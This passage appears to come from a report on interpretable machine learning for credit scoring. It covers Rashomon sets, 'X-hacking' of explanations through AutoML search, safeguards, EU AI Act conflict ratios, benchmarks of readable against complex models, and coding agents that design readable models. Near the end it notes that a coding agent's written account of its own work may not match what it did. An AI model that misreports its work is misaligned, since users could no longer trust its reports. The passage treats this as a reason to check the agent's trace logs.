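Coverage depends partly on how the band is built, so low coverage doesn't by itself show that the best model is unusual. The band shows uncertainty about the average, so it narrows as the number of models grows, even if the models disagree just as much. Suppose that at an income of 30,000 the models' curves are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With four models, the usual 95% band extends about 0.98 points either side of the average and contains roughly 67% of the individual models. With 16 models, it extends about 0.49 points and contains only 38%, so a typical model would often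 fall outside it. With two models, the band runs from one curve to the other, so coverage is almost automatically close to 100%.

Cavus and colleagues also found that coverage tended to be lower where a larger share of the trained models were near-best (a rank correlation of −0.53). They attribute this to more varied explanations in larger sets, but narrower bands would produce the same pattern.

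The individual plots are more persuasive. In a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, the best model's curve for surface area closely followed the average, with 90% coverage. In a dataset on forest fires, the best model's curve for temperature fell slightly while the average rose, and coverage was 30%. An analyst who saw only the best model might have reported that heat slightly reduces fires. But 21 of the 22 models for that dataset were near-best, which may mean that none of them had learned much.

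A follow-up by the same researchers, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), used synthetic data for which the true effects are known. The averaged curve was closer to the true effects than the best model's curve, especially when the data were noisy or the features interacted in complex ways. The method needs little extra computation because AutoML has already trained the additional models, which it would normally discard.

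The average is therefore a reasonable guide to how income relates to default, but a worse guide to the lender's loan decisions, because the lender doesn't use the average to make them.

### Searching for a convenient explanation

Someone who wants a particular explanation can exploit these differences by searching for an acceptably accurate model that gives it. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this practice X-hacking in their paper of that name. They modelled the term on p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only those with a significant result.

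They used 23 classification datasets. For each, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and called a model "defensible" if it was at least as accurate as the baseline. They first tried a simple form of cherry-picking, in which auto-sklearn spent an hour searching for accurate models, without regard to explanations. They then looked for models in which the baseline's most important feature, measured by the average size of its Shapley-based scores, was no longer among the top three.

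For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models met this condition. For about another third, nearly all of them did. The direction of an effect could sometimes change too. In a heart disease dataset, several models beat the baseline but reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could publish one of them as evidence that tall people are at lower risk, without mentioning the other models.

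Sharma and colleagues then built a search that aimed both to raise accuracy and to reduce the importance of a chosen feature. They ran it for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the top four in every dataset, once with Bayesian optimisation and once with random sampling. For most features, Bayesian optimisation reduced the importance further and reached random sampling's best result three hours earlier on average. For the others, random sampling reached Bayesian optimisation's best result about 55 minutes earlier.

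Sharma and colleagues describe Bayesian optimisation as three times faster, but that ratio compares the two average leads, 180 minutes and 55 minutes, so a given search may not finish in a third of the time. For 20 of the 92 features, neither method found a defensible model.

The time needed to find a first usable model is easier to interpret. The directed search moved the top feature out of the top three within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those 15. It took 2 minutes and 17 seconds on a credit approval dataset and 55 minutes on another credit dataset, credit-g.

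These results depend on a loose standard for which models are defensible. A default random forest can score well below the best available model, so some of the models may fall outside any strict Rashomon set. A reviewer who insisted on a score within 1% of the best would leave less room for manipulation. Sharma and colleagues also estimated the Shapley-based scores from small samples of 100 test rows per dataset, so chance may have caused some of the changes in rank.

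They used simulations to find out what makes a feature vulnerable. When two features carried nearly the same information, importance could shift from one to the other without making the model less accurate. This became harder as noise made the features less alike, and would be impossible if all the features were independent. The lender could use this to judge which of its own features are vulnerable. Time in the current job and the age of the first credit account overlap, so a search could probably make either look unimportant. Missed payments has no such close substitute in the table.

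### AutoGluon and H2O

The AutoML tool may also affect how many convenient explanations are available. Woźnica and colleagues compared AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets with two possible outcomes each, using four-fold cross-validation and a limit of two hours per fold. To decide which models scored as well as the best one, they tried tolerances from 1% to 25% of its score.

To measure the risk, they count how often each feature ranks among the top $k$ in the near-best models, and use the most widely shared one:

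$$\text{XHack}(k, M, \epsilon) = 1 - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\left|\{h \in R_\epsilon(h_0, M) : \varphi(h)(f) \le k\}\right|}{\left|R_\epsilon(h_0, M)\right|}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of features, and $\varphi(h)(f)$ is the rank of feature $f$ in model $h$, where 1 is the most important. Suppose the lender has ten near-best models and looks only at the top feature of each. Missed payments ranks first in six models, loan amount in three and income in one. The most common top feature appears in 6 of 10 models, so the value is $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$.

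With AutoGluon, most datasets had values close to zero at small tolerances. H2O's values were higher and varied more across datasets, and the gap remained as the tolerance grew. H2O's near-best models also disagreed more in their predictions, even though there were fewer of them. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking.

They state that a value of zero rules out manipulation without a loss of performance. This does not follow from the formula. Suppose the lender now looks at the top three features, and the ten models rank them like this:

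| Feature | Models with it in the top three |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 of 10 |
| Loan amount | 7 of 10 |
| Income | 5 of 10 |
| First credit account | 4 of 10 |
| Term | 3 of 10 |
| Time in job | 1 of 10 |

Every model has missed payments in its top three, so the value is zero. But a lender could choose any of five models to show that income hardly matters, or any of the other five to show the opposite. A value of zero guarantees agreement on only one feature. If income is in dispute, the lender should look at the row for income.

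The value also cannot reach 1, which is supposed to mean that any explanation is possible. Each model has $k$ of the $p$ features in its top $k$, so at least one feature must appear in the top $k$ of at least $k/p$ of the models. The value therefore cannot exceed $1 - k/p$, which is 0.5 for the lender's six columns and a top three. Values for tables with different numbers of columns are not directly comparable, but two tools can still be compared on the same tables.

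Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory with more, which may explain why its near-best sets were small. The cap could have made H2O look less hackable than it is, because models in a small set are more likely to agree by chance and a set with one model always scores zero. But the cap could also have changed the mix of models, so its effect on hackability is less clear.

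Woźnica and colleagues also calculated importance scores differently for the two tools. They used permutation importance for every AutoGluon model and most H2O models, but took the scores of H2O's neural networks from the networks' weights. Two H2O models might therefore rank features differently only because their scores were calculated differently. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%, so this could account for some of the gap. To find out how much, the researchers could recalculate every ranking with one method and give both tools the same number of models.

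### An old problem made cheaper

This problem also arises without automation. Breiman described the Rashomon effect in 2001, and an analyst who builds ten models by hand can report whichever is most convenient. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, treats the problem as arbitrariness in how people select a model, which arises from choices made during development. People make these choices with or without AutoML.

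Automation mainly reduces the time and skill needed to find a model with the desired accuracy and explanation. An analyst might need weeks and would have to know what to try, while Sharma and colleagues' search often took minutes. They add that a person could use a search to find the model and then present it as the result of ordinary human decisions, though they have no evidence that anyone has done this.

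Automation also makes it easier to make honest mistakes. Woźnica and colleagues argue that a tool that returns one best model gives the impression that there is only one correct answer, especially to users who know little about machine learning. Such a user may report that model's top feature as a discovery, even without having looked for a convenient result.

However, if the search keeps a complete log, the lender can measure the problem by retraining the near-best pipelines and counting how many of them give income an important role. Most users do not get this measurement automatically, since Woźnica and colleagues know of no AutoML framework that reports how much explanations vary among its near-best models.

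Choosing a model for its explanation can also be legitimate. Rudin recommends it, partly because when many models score about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. In an experiment with 108 people, Rosenberger and colleagues used software to adapt additive models to individual users. The adaptation gave different users different models but did not significantly improve their understanding.

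If the lender chooses a near-best model that gives little weight to time in the job, uses it for every decision and explains the choice, applicants who have just changed jobs benefit. But if that model gets the same information from the date of the first credit account, the lender's decisions may hardly change, even though the importance chart is accurate. The lender would also mislead people if it cited the model as proof that time in the job has nothing to do with default, because other good models give it more weight.

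### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for the lender to write down, before the search starts, the search space, the metric, the tolerance, the explanation method and the rule for choosing among models that score almost equally well. Sharma and colleagues think such plans could help if they cover every model and setting that the search may try. Someone could still design the search space to favour a particular answer, but the plan would let a reviewer see that design.

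A reviewer with access to the data can also run a separate search and draw a histogram of the explanations it produces. Suppose the reviewer finds 400 near-best models, and income is more important in 396 of them than in the model the lender reported. That would justify asking questions, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, because an honest search sometimes returns an unusual model. The reviewer's search may also fail to represent the pipelines a reasonable analyst would have considered.

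Other proposals replace the single explanation with a range:

- Donnelly (2026), in *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, calculates bounds on a feature's importance across many near-best models, allowing for relevant factors that nobody measured.
- *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* describes a method that returns a few valid models with explanations as different as possible, so that a person can compare them.
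- *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows how the prediction for one person changes with the modelling decisions, and uses a small tree to identify the decisions that matter most.

All of these depend on having a good sample of near-best models, which the log of a Bayesian optimisation may not provide, because that search concentrates on finding the best one. Ewald and colleagues therefore designed a search for the whole set. After each trial, the program uses a surrogate to sort the candidates into almost certainly near-best, almost certainly not, and undecided. It also tracks which candidates could be the best, because the cutoff for near-best depends on the best score. It then runs the trial that should most reduce the uncertainty about both the undecided candidates and the possible best ones. On average, this identified near-best candidates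 more accurately than Bayesian optimisation or random trials.

However, each additional model published from the set can give an attacker more information about the training data, as *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* shows. A lender's training data are its customers' financial records, so it could give the whole set to an auditor in confidence and publish only the ranges.

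### Conflicting predictions and the EU AI Act

The refused applicant may care less about importance scores than about whether an equally good model would have approved the loan. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that European law gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to check. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the rules on documentation and on information for users mention accuracy or performance for "specific persons". They reason that if good models contradict each other about someone, none of them can predict reliably for that person.

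They propose reporting a conflict ratio for each individual:

$$c_R(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x, R),\; n_0(x, R)\}}{|R|}$$

$n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of near-best models that predict each of the two outcomes for person $x$. If 13 of the lender's 20 near-best models lead to a refusal and 7 to an approval, the ratio is 7/20, or 0.35. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers supply a tool for calculating the ratio, and that the organisations using the system refer people with high ratios to human decision-makers. They acknowledge that referring people in this way goes beyond what the Act requires.

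The lender could not rely on its search log to calculate the ratio, because models trained on the same rows tend to make the same mistakes and so understate the conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 decision trees to predict employment from US census survey data and found the fewest conflicts when every tree used the same 7,000 rows. They found far more when each tree used a random resample of those rows, about as many as when they collected fresh data for every tree. Relatively few models may be enough. On the COMPAS data, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for a complete list of more than two million near-best sparse trees.

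Their definition of comparable accuracy is loose, though. In the employment experiment, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, and the tolerance admitted trees with accuracy as low as 67.6%. Such models may disagree about a person because some of them are worse. The ratio also measures only agreement between models. If a clerk has entered two missed payments for someone who never missed one, every model may wrongly refuse them.

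The legal argument is also open to dispute, because the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could argue that accuracy figures for groups, such as young or self-employed borrowers, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply and expect technical standards to settle how providers must measure performance.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of those standards, on quality management. An amendment has also postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for the category of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring.

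## Whether interpretable models can match complex ones in accuracy

If a single additive model predicted default as well as the lender's average of nine models, the lender could show a refused applicant the whole calculation without losing accuracy. Breiman doubted that interpretable models this accurate are common, while Rudin thinks they are. Later studies appear to support both of them, partly because some count how often each model wins and others measure the difference in accuracy. A readable model can lose on nearly every dataset and still be only slightly less accurate.

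### An early test with Auto-WEKA

Auto-WEKA suits this question because it searches over many interpretable classifiers and many complex ones. Freitas (2019), in *Automated Machine Learning for Studying the Trade-off Between Predictive Accuracy and Interpretability*, ran it on each of 16 datasets, five times with a five-hour limit and five times with a 20-hour limit. The search optimised only AUC. Freitas counted decision trees, rule lists, decision tables, Bayesian networks, nearest neighbours and logistic regression as interpretable. For each dataset and time limit, Freitas compared the test-data AUC of the best interpretable model from the five runs with that of the best non-interpretable model.

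The readable model performed best on 4 of the 16 datasets after the five-hour runs and on 7 after the 20-hour runs. Someone willing to accept an AUC 0.01 lower would have preferred it on 8 datasets after the shorter runs and on 10 after the longer ones.

These counts treat a dataset as a loss for readable models if none of the five runs returned one, which happened on six datasets in the short runs and four in the long ones. Where the runs returned both kinds of model, the readable one won or came within 0.01 on 8 of 10 datasets in the short runs and 10 of 12 in the long ones. On the other two datasets in each case, it lost by between 0.028 and 0.08.

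An automated search can return only complex models even when an interpretable one would be nearly as accurate. On a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loans, all ten search runs returned support vector machines, neural networks or ensembles. Coors and colleagues later used the same data and found that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.796 for their best model.

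The rise from four wins to seven is probably not a benefit of longer searching. The three additional wins came on small photographs, handwritten digits and data from a semiconductor factory. On all three, the best complex model scored lower after the longer search, and the best readable model improved only on the semiconductor data. With five runs per dataset, chance could easily produce such changes.

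Freitas also defines readability broadly. A logistic regression counts as readable even on a dataset with 5,000 columns, and Freitas acknowledges that users may not be able to understand a model even when its type is readable.

### An additive system on 29 datasets

Coors and colleagues expected an interpretable AutoML system to do as well as a complex one on most tasks. They ran their own system on 29 datasets from a public benchmark that gives every system an hour per fold, although theirs sometimes took longer. They call it "very competitive" on most tasks, but the tuned version without deep trees, which a person can read in full, did worse than H2O on all 29 datasets. On the 18 with two classes, the gap in AUC ranged from 0.001 to 0.125, with a median of 0.032.

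| Dataset | Rows | Additive system | Linear model | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 748 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| German loans | 1,000 | 0.763 | 0.786 | 0.789 |
| Vowel sounds | 5,404 | 0.906 | 0.813 | 0.968 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.937 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| Numerai (finance) | 96,320 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| Higgs (physics) | 98,050 | 0.745 | 0.680 | 0.814 |

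Part of this gap probably comes from the software rather than the limits of additive models. An additive model can fit straight lines as well as curves, so it should rarely do worse than a linear one. But the linear model that Coors and colleagues tuned for an hour beat their additive system on 12 of the 18 datasets. Tuning also made the additive system worse on 13 of the 18, and Coors and colleagues concede that their tuning method could be improved.

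When the better of the two readable models is used for each dataset, the median AUC gap to H2O falls to 0.023, and six datasets are within 0.01. This comparison slightly favors the readable models because the better one is chosen after seeing the scores. An AUC gap of 0.023 means the complex model ranks about 23 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower.

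### Readable models compared with one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 137 tabular datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 with two classes. They count 16 methods, but four appear in both groups, so only 12 are different. They used established software and tuned each method separately on each dataset, with up to 50 trials.

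For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, a neural additive model and polynomial regression formed a second group, and plain linear models were near the bottom. The scores of the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression did not differ by a statistically significant amount, even though symbolic regression returns a short formula.

The methods showed no such order on the two-class tables, which are closer to the lender's problem. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. Optimised sparse trees were about as accurate as ordinary decision trees and had far fewer branches, though they took roughly 100 times as long to train.

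Billa and colleagues included no complex models, so their study cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable one. It does suggest that the explainable boosting machine is the best readable model to compare with complex ones.

They also discuss an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues (2025), which focused on additive models. They say it provides "strong evidence against the presumed trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, but note that it left out other kinds of interpretable models and used a narrow set of datasets.

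### The 2026 leaderboard

TabArena, the benchmark of 51 datasets on which Fu and colleagues tested their coding agent, gives a less encouraging result. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces its leaderboard as of 10 June 2026. One can convert a difference between two Elo ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, into an expected share of wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

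| Model | Setup | Rating | How often the explainable boosting machine should beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Four-hour search | 1695 | 8% |
| TabPFN-3 | Default settings | 1673 | 9% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Tuned and averaged | 1433 | 28% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Tuned and averaged | 1272 | |
| Random forest | Tuned and averaged | 1171 | 64% |
| Linear model | Tuned and averaged | 962 | 86% |

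The comparison with LightGBM is the fairest, because the benchmark tunes both models and averages several tuned versions of each. The explainable boosting machine loses to LightGBM about seven times in ten. It loses to TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, about nine times in ten, even though it was tuned and TabPFN-3 ran once with its default settings. But it clearly beats the random forest, the model Freitas's searches had selected most often.

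The rating of 1272 may also be slightly too high for a model that a lender could read. An average of several additive models is additive if the software averages their log-odds. If it averages their probabilities, as ensembles often do, the result is not an exact sum of curves. A lender that needed an exact sum would have to use one of the tuned versions alone, with some loss of accuracy.

None of these ratings measures how large the differences are. TabArena also measures improvability, the average percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 and an improvability of 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5, compared with 1631 and 11.0% for TabPFN-3. The 235-point lead implies that the newer model wins 79% of the time, but its error is typically only about 4% lower. If the error is one minus the AUC, that would raise an AUC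 of 0.800 to about 0.809.

A similar lead can also reflect a much larger difference in accuracy. In one table in *TabAbax* (2026), the foundation model TabICLv2 leads tuned and averaged linear models by 227 points. Their improvability figures, 19% and 31%, imply that TabICLv2's error is about 15% lower, which would raise an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.830. The 161 points between LightGBM and the explainable boosting machine could therefore mean a trivial or a substantial loss of accuracy. This may explain why Kruschel and colleagues found little evidence of a trade-off even though the leaderboard shows a clear order.

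The complex models are also improving quickly. TabPFN-3 was the best single model in June, but in *TabAbax*'s November table of 99 methods its average rank is 20.8, and a foundation model named Kumo-Tabular leads with 6.2. Ratings depend on which models are included, so the rating of 1272 does not carry over to the newer table. But unless additive models have improved too, the gap between them and the best model has grown.

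### Neural networks with a readable last step

Some researchers keep a complex network and make only its final calculation readable. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, first train an ordinary neural network on a table. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the network's last hidden layer as a list of learned features, of which only some should be active for any one row. The prediction is

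$$\hat y = W M^{\top} h$$

where $h$ holds the activity of the learned features, $M^{\top}$ converts it back to the hidden layer and $W$ is the network's final layer. Multiplying $W$ by $M^{\top}$ gives one weight per feature and class, so a person can see how much each feature counts for each answer. Finally, another program looks for a short rule that describes the rows on which each feature is strongly active.

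Elhadri and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. They report macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. Four of the seven show the range of results:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
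| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |

XNNTab was never more than 0.001 behind the ordinary network, so making the last step readable lost almost no accuracy. XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, beat XNNTab on six of the seven datasets, and its median lead over all seven was 0.016.

All the models in the table used the same data splits and 100 tuning trials, but for logistic regression, Elhadri and colleagues varied only the number of training steps, not the penalty on large weights, so its scores may be too low. They did not test an explainable boosting machine. They also compared XNNTab with newer neural networks, but they copied those networks' scores from papers that had split the data differently, so small differences in that comparison mean little.

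Miftachov and colleagues found a similarly small loss of accuracy for their foundation model, which predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes. The model averaged 82.87% over 55 datasets, compared with 82.91% for a version that had the same further training but an ordinary last layer. The original model, TabICL, reached 83.33% when averaging many predictions, as it usually does.

The model loses accuracy when the explanation has to be short. When it reaches 82.87% accuracy, its weights are as spread out as if it were using 29% of the training rows equally. For a lender that trained on 32,000 loans, that would be about 9,200 past borrowers for each applicant. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the model to five neighbours, which a loan officer could look through, accuracy fell to 81.28%.

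XNNTab has the same difficulty on some data. Its predictions use an average of about three active features for spam, 19 for German loans, and 115 for forest cover.

### Pixels, words and sounds

A person can understand the columns of a table even when the model is hard to follow, but a single pixel in a photograph means little on its own. An additive model can fit a curve to every pixel, but those curves don't explain why the picture shows a coat. The datasets of Coors and colleagues include Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. On it, their additive system had a log-loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, of 0.608, compared with 0.407 for the linear model and 0.294 for H2O. The additive model was therefore much less accurate than the other two and no easier to understand.

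Some of the readable models' wins in Freitas's study also came on images, but against weak competitors. After the 20-hour runs, naive Bayes beat a random forest on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.718. Neither model is well suited to photographs, and none of Freitas's runs selected a convolutional network. On the full version of CIFAR-10, every hand-built network that Pang and colleagues tested labelled at least 95% of the images correctly.

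Nearest neighbours did better on handwritten digits, with an AUC of 0.995 in both sets of runs, while the best complex model scored 0.996 in one and 0.986 in the other. A person can check a nearest-neighbour prediction by looking at the most similar digits. The method works here because the digits are small and simple, whereas two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel.

Text and sound are sometimes easier, because people can turn them into meaningful columns. Word counts, for example, have a clear meaning, although they discard word order. On a spam dataset made mostly of word and character frequencies, Elhadri and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.921 for logistic regression, 0.948 for XNNTab and 0.957 for XGBoost. On the Amazon reviews mentioned earlier, carefully tuned logistic regression nearly equalled one convolutional network. Simple models can still miss how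 even a few meaningful measurements combine. On the vowel recordings in the table above, which someone had reduced to five numbers, the linear model was 0.155 behind H2O and the additive system was 0.062 behind.

Two network designs are meant to process raw inputs, such as images, through intermediate steps that people can read. A concept-bottleneck network for identifying birds first predicts named concepts, such as "yellow beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The second step can be as simple as logistic regression. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the weighted similarities, so its predictions can be explained by showing which parts look alike, such as the wings of two birds.

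How much accuracy a model loses by using a concept bottleneck depends largely on whether people or the model choose the concepts. XNNTab learns its own features, which helps explain why it lost almost no accuracy. If people fix the list in advance, the final step cannot use anything the list omits. Suppose two equally common species of gull differ only in leg colour, and leg colour is not on the list. Even a network that recognises every listed concept perfectly will misidentify half of these gulls. If they make up 4% of the photographs, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

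Designers can recover some of this by training both steps together, with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_y + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal L_{c_k}$$

where $\mathcal L_y$ is the error on the species, $\mathcal L_{c_k}$ is the error on concept $k$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. But concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. The network might give "yellow beak" a score of 0.94 for one gull and 0.97 for the other. Anyone reading the scores would see a yellow beak in both cases, while the final step could use the difference to tell the species apart. Accuracy would rise, and the score would no longer mean only what its label says.

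The rule used to label a learned feature can miss most of the people the feature applies to. On the Adult data, Elhadri and colleagues describe one feature with the rule "female, 18 or younger, and working at most 24 hours a week". The feature was strongly active for 978 people, but the rule covers only 236 of them (24%). Every training row that fits the rule activates the feature, so the label is incomplete but not false.

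Similarity can mislead in the same way. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues compared the five patients their model treated as most similar to a new patient with the five that ordinary nearest neighbours would pick. Their model's choices were relatively closer to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, but further away in insulin and skin thickness. The model was also more accurate than nearest neighbours, at 75.3% against 68.8%, though on only 154 test patients. It had apparently learned which measurements matter, but a doctor who assumed its "similar" patients were similar in every respect would be wrong.

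An accuracy comparison between concept-bottleneck networks and ordinary ones has to account for the extra labels. Someone must mark the concepts in the training images, and an ordinary network is usually trained without those labels. If the two perform equally well, the concept labels may have made up for accuracy lost to the bottleneck. A fairer test would train the ordinary network to predict the concepts as well as its usual output.

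### What makes the gap larger

Interactions between features have the clearest effect. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* shows this with three artificial datasets where the true relationship is known. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that each model predicts. The last column is the paper's own method, which produced the separate curves for working days and days off.

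| What the effect of the third feature depends on | One curve per feature | Curves and pairs | Several curves per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the second feature is positive | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Whether the first and second are positive | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| The exact value of the second feature | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

Adding pairwise terms to an additive model nearly eliminates the error when only two features interact, but not when three do. If loan amount mattered more only for borrowers with both low incomes and long loan terms, such a model could only approximate the effect.

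The same paper compares the models on 24 real datasets, without tuning any of them. XGBoost beat the model with one curve per feature on 12 of the 14 datasets with a numerical outcome, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. On those 12 numerical datasets, allowing up to two curves per feature closed a median of 17% of the gap, up to four closed 37%, and up to eight closed 49%. Accuracy therefore improves gradually as the model gets harder to read, with no obvious point at which to stop adding curves.

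Noise should make the accuracy gap smaller, according to Rudin's argument about large Rashomon sets. The Numerai data fit this. No model scored far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the additive system was only 0.004 behind H2O. But noise doesn't guarantee a small gap. The Higgs dataset is almost the same size, and even H2O was far from perfect on it, yet H2O beat the additive system by 0.069. This is probably because the particles' measurements interact strongly, though Coors and colleagues did not test this.

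The effect of sample size depends on which models are compared. On the blood-donor and German loan data, with 1,000 rows or fewer, a readable model came within 0.003 of H2O. A small dataset may have too few rows for a complex model to learn complicated patterns reliably. Billa and colleagues also found that symbolic regression did worse relative to other readable methods as the number of rows grew, apparently because its formulas stayed very short.

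Small tables used to suit simple models, but they may now be where foundation models help most, because these models have already been trained on other tables. According to Codesota, TabPFN-3 leads the best boosted trees by about 250 points on the 36 smaller TabArena datasets. Codesota gives no separate rating for the explainable boosting machine on these datasets.

Billa and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a table's general properties, which of two readable methods would do better. It worked for numerical outcomes, but for classification it rarely did better than predicting the average difference every time. If such properties can't predict the difference between two readable methods for classification, they are unlikely to predict how much accuracy the lender would lose by giving up its average of nine.

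### What the lender would give up

The lender can measure the gap on its own data. Suppose it tests both models on 8,000 loans, of which 8% defaulted. An AUC near 0.80 then has a standard error of about 0.011. Both models face the same borrowers, so their errors tend to move together. If the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.011 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.9)} \approx 0.005$$

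so the lender could just about detect a gap of 0.01. If it finds a smaller one, it has little reason to keep the nine models.

Published results suggest the gap on a loan table would be modest. On the German loans, the Adult data and the bank marketing data, the better readable model scored between 0.003 and 0.028 below H2O, and neither readable model was an explainable boosting machine. The lender might well accept a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 to get exact explanations. The loss could be larger if the lender compared the additive model with one of the newest foundation models.

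Replacing a complex model with an interpretable one loses much more accuracy when many measurements combine to determine the outcome, as in the physics data, and it loses the most with photographs. For photographs, the practical alternative to an ordinary network is a network with a last step people can interpret, which leaves most of the calculation as opaque as before.

Accuracy on the lender's actual problem, predicting next year's defaults, is harder to judge. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later data and on groups absent from training. The paper warns that a random split overestimates models that exploit information from later periods. In its tests on later data, foundation models remain competitive on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and conventional neural networks do better on new groups and on larger tables. But none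 of its 11 models is an explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues tested explainable boosting machines on shifted data, and for numerical outcomes they stayed near the top, but the comparison included only other readable models. Neither study shows whether an additive model would lose more or less accuracy than boosted trees when interest rates change.

These benchmarks also don't test how accurate a model can be while people can still understand it. TabArena ranks explainable boosting machines by how well they predict, regardless of how many curves and surfaces they contain. A fairer test for the lender would limit each additive model to what a loan officer can explain correctly, then compare it with the best complex model on loans made after those in the training data.

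## What models and coding agents report about their own work

The lender could also hand the whole task to a coding agent and ask for a model that the lender's staff can explain. Suppose the agent returns a model that prints its equation, along with a chart of permutation importance and two paragraphs on how the agent chose the features. The lender then has three accounts of the same model, each based on different evidence.

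| Account | What the lender can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model prints its own structure | The exact calculation, if the printed text matches the code that predicts | Whether it does match |
| A separate method adds a report | Roughly how predictions respond to each column | Where the report is wrong, and why the agent chose this model |
| The language model describes its work in words | What the agent was apparently trying to do, and what to check first | Whether it did those things, and for those reasons |

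The lender can check the equation and the chart by changing an applicant's income and running the model again. The two paragraphs describe past events, so the lender needs the trace log to check them. The log records what the agent tried, in order, with the results.

### Coding agents that design readable models

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of models for tabular data. The models had to be accurate and easy for a language model to read. The researchers expect agents to do more and more data analysis, and they think charts made for people can be hard for agents to use.

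Each design is Python code with three functions, which fit the model to data, make predictions, and print a description of the fitted model. The coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) changes the code, runs two evaluations, records the idea and its scores, and tries again, typically 50 to 200 times. Its instructions were to build something new rather than adjust the settings of a known model. Nine runs produced 467 working designs, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing methods.

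The first evaluation measures accuracy on 65 tables with numerical outcomes, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns. Singh and colleagues ranked all 483 models by their error on each table, averaged each model's ranks and divided by the number of models, so lower is better.

The second evaluation tests reading. The software fits the design to artificial data from a known function and gives only the printed text to another language model, GPT-4o, with a question about the model's behaviour. For example, a ridge regression might print

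$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

and the question might be what it predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other features are 0. The answer is 5.97. Harder questions give a target prediction and ask which input would produce it. The agents could see 43 of these tests while they worked, and Singh and colleagues held back another 157.

| Model | Average rank for accuracy | Held-out reading tests passed |
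|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 73% |

TabPFN is an existing foundation model, and the agents designed the other four. The most readable existing methods, linear regression and a small tree, passed 69% and 66% of the tests, but their accuracy ranks were between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM therefore seems to be nearly as accurate as a foundation model and as readable as a linear regression.

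### An equation that does not make the predictions

HingeEBM predicts in two stages. The first gives each feature a line that can bend at two points:

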